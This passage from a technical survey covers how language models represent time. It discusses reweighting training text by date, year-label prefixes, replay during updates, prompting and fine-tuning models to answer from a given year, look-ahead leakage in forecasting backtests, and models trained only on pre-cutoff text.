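with coverage measured relative to all text about the period. If the model judged change by mentions alone, b would be 1, and if it relied on statistics, b would be near 0. The constant a would capture any general tendency to overstate or understate growth, whatever the coverage. In the example of the fires, where coverage quadruples in relative terms and nothing else changes, b = 0.5 and a = 0 would mean that the model reported a doubling.

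A correlation of this kind could still have another cause, since writers may also exaggerate more about subjects that get more coverage. Training two small models on the same invented events would rule this out. Both corpora would describe a town with the same number of fires in each decade, but one would mention the later fires four times as often. If the model trained on that corpus gave a higher number of fires for the later decade, only the coverage could explain it.

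## Reweighting, replaying and dating the training text

If a model misjudges some periods because its corpus contains little about them, its developer can try giving text from those years more weight, returning to older text when updating the model, or marking each document with its date. The mix of text affects how a model represents time. Van Adrichem and colleagues found, for example, that OLMo 2's associative current year changed when training switched from one corpus to another. But none of these methods can supply a fact that the corpus lacks, and all of them depend on dates, which most web pages don't include.

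### Weighting text by date

Let p(t) be the share of a corpus that comes from period t, q(t) the share the developer wants, and L(t) the model's average loss on text from that period. Ordinary training pushes down Σ p(t) L(t). If the developer multiplies the loss on every text from period t by

w(t) = q(t) / p(t),

training pushes down Σ p(t) w(t) L(t) = Σ q(t) L(t) instead, which is the loss on a corpus with the desired shares. Drawing texts from period t w(t) times as often has the same effect on average.

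If 90% of a corpus is recent, 9% comes from a middle period and 1% is old, and the developer wants each period to make up a third of the training, the old text needs a weight of 33.3. A milder target makes each period's share proportional to the square root of its original share, which gives the old text 7.4% of the training.

| Period | Share of corpus | Weight for equal shares | Weight for square-root shares |
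|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 90% | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Middle | 9% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Old | 1% | 33.3 | 7.4 |
| Effective sample | 100% | 8% | 61% |

The last row measures the cost. When a few texts carry most of the weight, an average over the whole corpus depends on those few and becomes noisier. The effective sample is the size of an unweighted sample with the same noise, as a share of the original:

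effective sample = 1 / Σ p(t) w(t)².

For equal shares, the recent text adds 0.12 to the sum, the middle period 1.23 and the old text 11.11, which is 89% of the total of 12.47. Dividing 1 by 12.47 gives 8%. The formula assumes that texts are independent and equally variable, and it measures noise rather than knowledge, so it is only a rough guide to what a language model would lose. Discarding text until the periods were equal would waste more, leaving 3% of the corpus.

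In practice, the drawback is repetition. If the corpus has 10 trillion tokens and the training run is equally long, a third of the run is 3.3 trillion tokens. The model would read the 100 billion old tokens 33 times each and see only 37% of the recent ones. Real English text would need a little less repetition. If talkie's pre-1931 text were added to FineWeb and given a third of such a run, the model would read it about 20 times.

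Some repetition helps a model retain rare facts, but it also teaches exact wording. When the Pile's developers repeated its Wikipedia pages, models became most familiar with that month's version. A misread word in a scan would also recur 33 times. Old prejudices would gain weight too, because old text, including a nineteenth-century encyclopedia's claims about race or women, would make up a third of the training text instead of a hundredth. If a developer filtered out such passages, the model would learn less about what people of the time believed.

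Even models trained only on old text run short of it. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens for a model with 7.24 billion parameters, or about 7.5 tokens per parameter, while Thomas and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter. Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, had 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX*.

There is little direct evidence on how well weighting works in pretraining. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) used the formula to weight artificial mathematical tasks so that every part of their range counted about equally in training. This helped somewhat when the tasks came from a distribution with many extreme values and the test tasks differed greatly from the training ones. It made practically no difference for another family of distributions. These tasks have little in common with historical text, so the result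 shows only that the gains from weighting can be small.

Weighting also doesn't resolve conflicts between text from different periods. If every year had equal weight, a model asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain, with no date given, would favor whoever had held the job longest, because his name would be right for the most years. That coach may have left as long ago as Tuchel did.

### Choosing a target

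Sampling the same amount of text from each year suits questions about change over time. *HistoRAG* (2026) describes a search system for historians that finds passages in an archive and passes them to a language model. The system divides the period under study into windows of, say, five years and retrieves the same number of passages from each. Otherwise a query in modern wording would mostly find texts from the years whose vocabulary is closest to it. The system selects text for a single question rather than for training, but the argument for a balanced sample also applies to training text.

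Giving each subject date an equal share of the training text would also correct the skewed window described earlier, provided that text about each year mentioned events in proportion to their number. In the example of the chemical plant accidents, the blended estimate would rise from 0.056 a year to the true average of 0.127. If the rate has really fallen, the higher figure is a worse guide to next year.

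A developer can also equalize the amount of text by changing the length of the periods. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) divides the years 1750 to 1940 into periods with 10 million training tokens each, and makes each period as short as possible. This avoids repeating text, but periods with less surviving text must cover more years, and the model can't distinguish dates within a period.

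Weighting every event equally would help a model estimate base rates and date obscure events. The developer would divide each text's weight by the number of texts about the same event, so that a warehouse fire counted as much as a famous battle. This would reduce reporting bias within a year as well as between years. However, it would require software that recognizes when two texts describe the same event, and it would reduce training on the events people ask about most.

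If the goal is to meet readers' future needs, the mix should probably lean toward recent text. Thomas and colleagues also found support for this in fine-tuning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify software vulnerabilities, using examples from the latest year gave an average accuracy on the next year's cases 2.63 points higher than using the same number drawn from all earlier years. They also suggest choosing the mix by testing. When they compared models trained on the last five years of text with models trained on all of it, the model that did better on the latest year's test text also did better the following year in 97% of cases. On FineWeb, results on test text from five years earlier predicted the better model only 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Choosing a mix this way would still not reveal any loss of knowledge about earlier decades.

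### Putting the year in front of the text

A model can learn different answers for different years if it knows which year a text belongs to. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the principle for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. With years in place of sources, the model's prediction is

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, y) p(y | text), summed over years y.

The last factor is the model's estimate of the year from the text so far. If the developer writes the year at the start of each document, the model can use p(next token | text, y) directly instead of estimating the year.

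Zhao and Zhu (2026) show in *Specialists Learn Faster* that a year label reduces the lowest possible loss by the mutual information between the year and the answer given the subject, which is how much the year reveals about the answer once the subject is known. In the earlier example of the Paris Saint-Germain coaches, the lowest possible loss without a date was 0.90, and a year label would bring it to zero if no two coaches were mentioned in the same year. For a fact that never changes, such as the date of the Moon landing, the label doesn't reduce the lowest possible loss at all.

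Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, ran the first large test of such labels on facts that change. They further trained T5, a Google model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text, on news. They dated articles by the web address or the page's code, took a million from each year, and trained on those from 2010 to 2018. They trained one version without dates and another with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each text. The third version consisted of nine separate models, one per year.

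They then had the models fill in names and dates hidden in other news articles, and blanks in statements built from Wikidata, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" in 2012 or 2019. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Version | News, 2010–2018 | News, 2019–2020 | Changing facts, 2010–2018 | Changing facts, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
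| Nine yearly models | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, year prefix | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix helped on every measure, but by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. For a question about who led the British government in 2011, the model without dates named Theresa May, who was prominent in the later training years, while the model with prefixes correctly named David Cameron. Part of the gain may come from the question itself, since the model without dates was not given the year. On facts that change over time, the prefix made no difference for the smallest model (110 million parameters) and raised the score of the largest (11 billion) by 2.1 points.

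Dhingra and colleagues also tested the models' confidence about the future, using 86 statements about years after the training text. Some statements were about things that change often, such as where the Super Bowl takes place, and others were about things that stay the same, such as a landmark's location. As the years advanced, the model with prefixes became less sure about the changing facts, while its confidence in the permanent ones stayed steady until about 2022. The set of statements is small and was chosen by hand.

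Later work has tested labels on much more text, but the labels weren't dates. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address in front of it and reported that this sped up pretraining by up to 33%. An address may reveal that a page comes from an encyclopedia, but it seldom reveals when someone wrote it. In the last phase of training, the researchers left the addresses out so that users wouldn't need to supply one. The same step could make a model trained with year labels usable without them.

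Zhao and Zhu tested year labels in a more controlled setting. They invented 25,000 people whose employers and cities changed between 2000 and 2024, wrote about a thousand short records for each, and trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on them. When the records began with the year and were in random order, the model answered questions about every period well. When the same records were in chronological order, it did well only on the period it had just read. In that order, nearby records about a person usually give the same employer, so the year barely helps the model predict the employer during training, and by default the model hardly learns to use the year.

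Zhao and Zhu got better results with a compromise, shuffling the records up to 2020 and putting those from 2021 to 2024 in chronological order. Of the arrangements they compared, only this one scored high both on dated questions about the past and on undated questions about the present. A model trained this way also learned a changed fact in 16 to 44% fewer training steps than one trained on fully shuffled records. But Zhao and Zhu varied only the order and the labels, not the number of records per year, so they didn't test whether labels help with periods that have few records.

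Real text is also harder to date than invented records. Labeling web pages by crawl date would mark a page from 2009 as 2023 if a crawler returned to it that year, which would teach the model false associations. Old books have catalogue dates, but *Wieszcz-XIX* warns that these need an audit. For the Project Gutenberg library of digitized books, the study of language change combined catalogue entries, author details from Wikidata and dates inferred by language models, which it checked against works published between 1550 and 1850. If a model tends to date old material too late, the labels it infers would carry that error into the next model's training text.

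Dhingra and colleagues point out that a text's publication date, even when correct, can differ from the period the text describes. Only about 3.9% of the sentences in their corpus name a year between 2010 and 2018, and the date prefix gives the others an approximate date at best.

### A separate model for each period

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, keep periods apart by training six small models, or experts, on text from two-year slices of FineWeb-Edu crawls between 2013 and 2024. When a question concerns a given year, the system leaves out experts trained on later text and averages the others' predictions:

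P(next token) = Σ w_k P_k(next token), summed over the eligible experts k.

For a question about 2016, for instance, the system uses only the experts for 2013–2014 and 2015–2016. If these have equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 to the right name, the system assigns it 0.4. Faro and colleagues also tried a small network that sets the weights according to the question, and a version in which the experts get some further training together.

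Giving each expert equal weight is a form of reweighting, because the slices they are trained on range from 8.7 to 24.8 billion tokens. This doesn't require repeating text from the smaller slices, but an expert trained on less text may be worse.

On 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose answers change over time, the TiMoE versions with learned weights scored about 3% higher than existing models with around 3 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.2. Faro and colleagues stress that each expert has only 480 million parameters, but the six together have 2.9 billion, about as many as the models they were compared with. The comparison may also favor TiMoE because it received the year as a separate setting, while the other models received it only in the question. Leaving out later experts should mainly prevent answers from after the year in question, yet the clearest improvement was a drop in outdated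 and irrelevant answers.

The mixture had weaker general ability than a single model trained on all 100 billion tokens, averaging 49.6% on eight standard tests compared with 52.5%. Each expert had learned grammar, reasoning and common knowledge from about a sixth of the text. Combining the experts recovered little of the loss, since the mixture did about as well as the best single expert on each test.

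TiMoE's slices also follow crawl dates, as Faro and colleagues acknowledge, so the 2023–2024 expert was trained on many older pages and may have learned little that is specific to those years. The earliest slice begins in 2013, so the design does not correct the imbalance between the web era and earlier centuries.

### Replaying older text

When developers update a finished model, they usually use replay to limit forgetting, mixing older text into each update. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested replay with 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024, far more steps than in earlier studies. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it once on each later snapshot, using the same number of tokens each time.

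They compared replay with changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and with adding a penalty for moving away from the previous month's model. They also tried a more compute-intensive alternative, retraining a model from scratch about every two years, seven times in all, on equal amounts of text from each month available.

The table gives results for updated models trained on 440 billion tokens in total. Each number is the updated model's log perplexity minus that of a model trained on all months up to July 2024, so lower is better, and a negative number means the updated model did better than that model. A value of 0.082 means the updated model's perplexity was about 8.5% higher.

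| Method | Months before the latest update | Month of the latest update | Months not yet seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, falling learning rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Replay, every month equal | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, half new text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half new text, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
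| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replay, the model kept up with new text but forgot much of the old. One of the two penalties reduced the forgetting to 0.055, and the other had no effect. Replay removed nearly all of the forgetting. Compared with retraining, the version with half new text and a falling learning rate did almost as well on older months and better on new ones, with 2.6 times less computation. However, replay made performance on the newest text somewhat worse.

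Giving every month an equal share of each update did worst on new text because the shares add up to a heavy bias toward the earliest text. In the update for month t, each of the t months seen so far supplies 1/t of the tokens. The second month takes part in every update and accumulates 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/114, or about 4.3 updates' worth of tokens. The last month takes part only once and supplies 1/114 of an update, so the second month gets nearly 500 times as many tokens. Even with half of each update reserved for new text, the second month gets about five times as many tokens as the last. A developer who wants equal totals has to reduce the share of old text in each update.

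Replay also helped some subjects and hurt others. It improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum and of the documentation for NumPy, a numerical software library that dates from 1995. It worsened predictions for Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and for PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text predates the current software or the library itself. General ability hardly changed. The average score on 22 standard tasks was 49.6 without replay and 50.1 with half new text, against 50.6 for the model trained on everything.

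Forgetting was milder for facts than for web text in general. On proper nouns in Wikipedia articles, models without replay remained competitive even for older months, and they often performed best on a month's articles after training on snapshots from years later. Later pages evidently repeat many earlier facts. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, so pages that stayed online reappeared in later snapshots and acted as unplanned replay.

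Year labels might reduce the amount of replay needed. When Dhingra and colleagues updated their news models with text from 2019, the undated model improved on 2019 and got worse on 2010 to 2018. The model with year prefixes lost very little on the earlier years as long as no more than 60% of the text was new. With half new text, it needed only a thirtieth of the training steps to match a model retrained from scratch. Li and colleagues call timestamps a promising addition but didn't test them, and Fabre and colleagues call for training that accounts for when each text originated.

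### A test of reweighting on historical knowledge

No pretraining run described here weighted text by writing date or subject date and then measured what the model knew about history, so the most direct remedy for the uneven spread is untested. Li and colleagues gave each crawl month the same number of tokens, and Dhingra and colleagues took a million articles per year, assuming that all years mattered equally. Neither team compared its mix with text in its natural proportions, and all of their text came from the web era.

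The nearest evidence is a side experiment by Dhingra and colleagues. They extended the training period back to 2004 without adding training steps, so the later years got less training. On news from 2004 to 2009, the score rose by 6.3 points without year prefixes and 5.2 points with them. On later news it fell by 0.4 to 1.0 points. The gain was larger than the loss, but the experiment tested adding missing text, which is different from giving more weight to text already present.

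Researchers could test reweighting by training several models on the same number of tokens. All the models would draw on one set of reliably dated documents, such as newspapers, books, patents and scientific papers, plus the same undated web text. One would train on the natural mix of dated documents, one on equal shares of text written in each decade, one on shares proportional to the square root of each decade's natural share, and one on equal shares of text about each decade. Each would need a second version trained with year prefixes, to show whether labels help more than reweighting. Another model should repeat randomly chosen documents as often as the model balanced by decade of writing repeats old ones, to separate the effect of the dates from the effect of repetition. The models would have to be fairly large, since Dhingra and colleagues' smallest model gained nothing from date labels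 when tested on changing facts.

The run weighted by subject date may be the most useful in practice. For the 1950s, it could use the many recent web pages about the decade, which have no scanning errors, instead of repeating the small amount of text written then. The model would learn about the decade with hindsight, which is a much bigger drawback for imitating the period than for dating its events.

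The test of dating and calibration by decade proposed earlier would also work here. Researchers should add questions about recent facts, general ability and the rates of events with known statistics, and measure the share of old passages that the model reproduces word for word. If dating errors for 1850 shrank as text from that year was given more weight, the skew would be a cause of those errors. If the errors stayed the same while the model reproduced more old passages, the cause would be how little information the surviving text contains about when events happened, which weighting would not fix.

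## Making a model answer from a given year

Developers have to add date labels or replay during training. People who have only the finished model need another way to get answers that fit a particular year, and the difficulty depends on what they want. Someone who asks who coaches a football club needs the model to pick the right answer from the several it has learned. An economist who wants to know how well a model would have predicted the 2008 recession in 2007 needs it to answer without using anything written later. Any use of that later knowledge is called look-ahead, and it makes the model seem better at forecasting than it is.

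Researchers have tried three methods. They can name the year in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They can fine-tune the model on answers from that year. Or they can pretrain a new model only on text from before that year, so that it doesn't learn anything from later text.

### Answers a model has learned but doesn't choose

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao and colleagues tried to move Llama 2's peak year from 2019 to 2022, the year its training text ends. They needed many questions whose answers change over time, so they took 17,932 Wikipedia tables with information for every year from 2010 to 2023, had GPT-4 write questions about the columns, and read each year's answer from the table. After dropping near-duplicates and questions with too few different answers, they had 20,148 questions, which they named TAQA. The average question has 15.6 different answers. The researchers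 checked 200 questions by hand and judged 185 correct. They kept 9,000 for testing, and no Wikipedia page supplied both a training question and a test question.

They then compared three methods on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the prompting method, they added a phrase naming the year to the end of each question and put five sample questions with that year's answers before it. In fine-tuning, they trained the model on 5,000 questions with the target year's answers, without mentioning a date in training or testing. They chose questions on which the model's own answers had been closest to correct, so that training would steer it toward facts it already had. The third, adaptive method taught the model to answer from the latest year for which it seemed to know the answer, and to name that year.

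The scores, from 0 to 100, measure word overlap with the correct answer. In the last column, each answer's score is its best match with the correct answer for any year from 2000 to 2023.

| Method | 2021 answers | 2022 answers | Best match in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 2021 answers | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
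| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning on 2022 answers raised the 2022 score by 62%, from 17.2 to 27.9. This suggests that Llama 2 had already stored many of the newer answers but wasn't giving them. The clearest evidence is that a prompt with five sample questions achieved almost the same gain, even though it changed no weights and couldn't contain the answers to 9,000 other questions. The best-match score also hardly moved, as expected if the model was selecting differently from the same facts. Test questions that resembled the training questions didn't improve more than the rest. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not move the model toward the present, so the 2022 gain didn't come only from learning the format.

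The formula for year labels in the previous section suggests how this could work. If the model answers an undated question with a blend of its answers for each year, fine-tuning could shift the weight it puts on each year and leave its facts about each year unchanged. In the Paris Saint-Germain example, moving the weight to late 2022 would change the answer from Tuchel to Galtier without teaching the model anything about the club. The same shift would help with every other undated question, which is why 5,000 examples could improve the answers to 9,000 unrelated questions.

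Even after fine-tuning, the model scored only about half as high for 2022 as for its best match in any year. The best-match score exaggerates what the model has stored, because a guess at a frequent winner has about 15 chances to be right. The model improved more on popular questions, so it may not have stored obscure recent facts at all.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make the model answer from earlier years. Fine-tuning on 2010 answers multiplied the score for that year by up to 2.8. Targeting 2019 worked best, and the models for 2010, 2015 and 2019 did better on their own years than those for 2022 and 2023. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of text about the most recent years.

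However, a model that gives the 2010 answer has not lost the later ones. TAQA measures whether a model gives the right answer for a named year and doesn't test whether events after 2010 still influence it. This kind of fine-tuning may also change little besides the answers, since OLMo 2's verb tenses mostly stayed the same when researchers trained it on shifted years.

### Telling a model to ignore what came later

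Look-ahead is possible even if a model has never seen the question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how this happens. An event occurs after the date from which the model is supposed to answer, people write about it, and the text enters the training corpus before the cutoff. For example, a model with a later cutoff may recall the outcome when asked whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023.

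Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested whether instructions can stop a model from using later knowledge. They asked GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023, for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use nothing from after 2010. They put the instruction in the system prompt, the user's message or both. Errors are in percentage points.

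| Place of the instruction | Average error, 1990–2010 | Average error, after 2010 | Quarters declined, after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 0.22 | 0.61 | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.59 | 38 of 51 |

The instruction had no effect when it appeared only in the system prompt. The model correctly identified whether growth exceeded 2.5% for 98% of the quarters the instruction was meant to exclude, compared with 40% for the six quarters after its true cutoff. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for most of the later quarters and made larger errors on the rest.

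Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even the larger errors prove little. A researcher wants the answer that the same training procedure would have produced from text up to 2010, but the model's weights were trained on text up to 2023, and no prompt changes them. If the model predicts badly for years after 2010, it may be unable to recall the later figures or it may be imitating a worse forecaster, and the output looks the same either way. The problem also affects judgments that don't look like forecasts. A model trained on text up to 2007 might call an article about that year's housing market optimistic, while one trained on text about the 2008 crisis might call it negative.

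Removing dates and names from the text doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Given transcripts of earnings calls without names, dates or numbers, GPT-4o identified Apple's calls every time and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of them. It did much worse on short headlines and small companies.

#### Fake dates

Comparing a model's answers under a real date and an invented one avoids the need to know what an honest forecast would have been. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave three open models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) a forecasting task with the latest figures for interest rates, growth and inflation. A typical prompt set the date at May 15, 2005, told the model not to use any knowledge from after May 15, 2002 except the figures provided, and asked for the US central bank's interest rate a year later. A second prompt gave the same figures and restriction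 but set the date in February 2030. A model that followed the restriction would rely only on the figures in both cases, so its forecasts should be the same.

The researchers repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, drawing 100 forecasts per prompt. For every model and each of three economic variables, the forecasts under the two dates differed far more than chance would explain. The gaps were largest around the financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008, all three models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the true date because they usually treated the figures as the start of a recession. Given the figures from May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the true date because they identified a recovery from the pandemic. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave an explanation that mentioned no forbidden event, so reading the explanation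 wouldn't have revealed the problem.

These results show that the models broke the restriction, but many of the examples involve events between the restriction and the forecast date, which a real forecaster in 2008 would have known about. A second version of the test moved the restriction to the forecast date, and the models failed again. Here the true date could legitimately prompt the models to recall information about that period, so the failure alone doesn't prove look-ahead. But one of Qwen3's answers does show it directly, because its forecast from August 2008 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

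The test also assumes that a model has no other reason to treat 2005 and 2030 differently. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the future date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, and Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but these differences were generally smaller than those between true and invented dates.

#### Questions with and without known outcomes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and gave them questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had been settled before any of the models' cutoffs, and about 275 after all the cutoffs. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast both groups equally well. It closed 48% of the gap in Brier score. For business questions it closed 91%, but for politics and geopolitics only 33%, perhaps because elections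 and wars generate so much text.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little further difference. Models trained to reason left a larger gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events.

Li and colleagues tested whether the later questions were simply harder by comparing two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose text ended in September 2024, did worse, with a score of 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. This is good evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation, although it comes from only one pair of models.

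#### Having the model restate the limit

Better prompts can reduce the failures. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that told models their memory ended on a certain date. These worked better when the question was directly about a later event than when the event merely affected the answer. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added two short steps before the answer. In the first, Self-Recall, the model states its cutoff in a sentence. In the second, Question-Recall, it lists facts relevant to the question that were available by that date, with their years.

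To measure the effect, they collected 900 wars, battles and other events, 100 from each century from the thirteenth on, and kept only those the model could date correctly. They then asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred, with a cutoff between zero and nine years before it, so the right answer was always no. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with both recall steps. On questions that required working out what would have happened without the later event, GPT-4o improved from 50.5% to 66.4%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning cut its score on those questions to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up facts the model was supposed to leave out.

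The test with 900 events may overstate the improvement. Every cutoff fell in or before the year of the event, so a model that became more likely to say no would score higher. Adding events from before the cutoff, where the right answer is yes, would show whether this happened. Denying that a battle took place is also easier than forecasting as if it hadn't, and a third of GPT-4o's answers to the harder questions were still wrong.

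### Training a finished model on older text

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Time Machine GPT* that further training on old text, an alternative to prompting, only partly hides what a model already knows. They trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, on news and on Wikipedia as it stood at the end of that year. They then trained the 2022 model further on a billion tokens from each earlier year's data, a common way of adapting a model to the past.

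Researchers compared the two approaches by measuring perplexity on the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. The names were more predictable to the adapted models than to the models trained from scratch, even when the models' target year was two years before the leaders took office. "COVID-19" was also far too predictable to models adapted to years before the pandemic. Extra training moved the adapted models toward the earlier year but left some of the later knowledge in place.

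### Models trained only on earlier text

Time-bounded models avoid the problem of hidden knowledge because they should have no knowledge from after their cutoff, but they have less text to train on. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library, and went through the corpus about two and a half times.

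Other projects train a series of models with successive cutoffs. Ranke-4B has versions ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. ChronoGPT has a model of about 1.55 billion parameters for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers use it mainly to test forecasts without look-ahead.

Fine-tuning can reintroduce modern knowledge, because most example conversations are recent. Talkie's developers took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but later used Anthropic's Claude models to judge the answers and help generate conversations. They acknowledge that this influences the model anachronistically, and an earlier version began to answer in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing a response to contain only words found in its historical source, plus a short list of function words such as "the". For recent cutoffs,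 *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a looser filter, in which another model discards examples that contain facts liable to go out of date. Most examples passed the filter, since exercises in mathematics, coding and following instructions rarely depend on the year.

### How later text gets in

Removing all later text from an old corpus is difficult. An early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. The released model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers had used software that looked for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some later text. They say the likely sources are wrong dates in library records and modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Scanning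 software based on language models also sometimes inserts modern facts while transcribing an old page.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series. A library may date a series by the year it began, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. *Wieszcz-XIX* found translations made long after the original Polish or foreign work, and modern books with acceptable-looking catalogue dates. Its developer removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, after searching for words such as "gestapo" and for publishers' notices. Searching only for late years would have caused false alarms, because a 1908 loan could run until 1968 and scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989.

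Ranke-4B's developers try to prevent such errors. DGoettlich, a member of the project, said on the forum Hacker News that the team drops documents with doubtful dates, uses the latest date when there are several, and checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff and none from after it (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025).

#### Surprise at later events

Developers can check for leaks by measuring how surprising a model finds events from different periods. For a description of an event, surprise is the total loss on its tokens divided by its length in bytes:

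surprise = −Σ ln p(token) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

The factor ln 2 converts the result to bits, and measuring surprise per byte allows comparison between models with different vocabularies. A 100-byte description with a total loss of 90 has a surprise of 1.30 bits per byte. A model with a strict 1930 cutoff should have a higher surprise on a description of the 1969 Moon landing than on one of a similar event in 1910.

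Talkie's developers computed this for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues tested several time-bounded models on their Wikipedia events and found the same kind of rise around the models' cutoffs. Llama 3.1's loss on those events had hardly varied by decade.

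A rise in surprise shows that later text doesn't make up much of the corpus, but it can't rule out small leaks. The rise may also come as much from unfamiliar words and styles as from unknown events. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) had a related problem in *Reading or Remembering?* when they tried to detect which central-bank documents a model had seen in training. Their scores, based on the probability the model gave the words, sorted the documents by era and type instead. *Wieszcz-XIX* controls for this better by putting old and new vocabulary into matched sentences and testing modern models on the same sentences. Its largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for words from after 1918 than for words of the period, and the modern models showed no such gap.

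Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain events, using the questions described earlier. Fine-tuned talkie could explain 0.9% of the 1,025 events after its cutoff, or about nine, and one version of TypewriterLM could explain 0.6% of 1,168, or about seven. These low rates may partly reflect how little the models recall at all. TypewriterLM could explain only 20% of events before its cutoff, less than half of talkie's share, so it might fail to show a leak even if its training text contained one. Talkie didn't give both a correct account and the correct year for any event after 1930, although its developers had already found that it knew about some of them.

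### Are time-bounded corpora skewed too?

A model with a 1930 cutoff has a shortage of text about the years just before 1930, as current models do about recent years. If the amount of print was growing, the model should know most about a period some years before the cutoff. Neither talkie's developers nor Luo and colleagues report which year their models know best, but Luo and colleagues found that surprise starts rising shortly before the cutoffs, which fits a shortage of text about the final years.

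The evidence on whether these corpora lean toward their last decades is mixed. Talkie tends to write in too late a style, which suggests that later decades supply more of its text. TypewriterLM's corpus runs from 1700 to 1913, but most of its text dates from 1800 to 1900 rather than the last few years. Drinkall and colleagues deliberately drew news from the five years before each cutoff and favored the newest articles, so that each model would reflect the time of its cutoff.

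The choice of libraries introduces a different imbalance. One library in Kraków supplied almost four fifths of the text in *Wieszcz-XIX*, and 94% of the scanned documents are periodical issues. TypewriterLM's corpus is mostly American and British. A model meant to answer from 1913 and trained on such a corpus therefore reflects what certain libraries collected and scanned.

### What time-bounded models can show as controls

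Time-bounded models can provide a baseline for memory that modern models can't. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so pure guessing gives 0.5. For each date, they used the ChronoGPT model whose training data ended the year before, and this series scored 0.48. A single ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the quarters after 2011, about which it could know nothing. It tended to answer one way for some years and another way for others, and this pattern happened to match the economy. Without the control, a researcher would have mistaken that score for memory.

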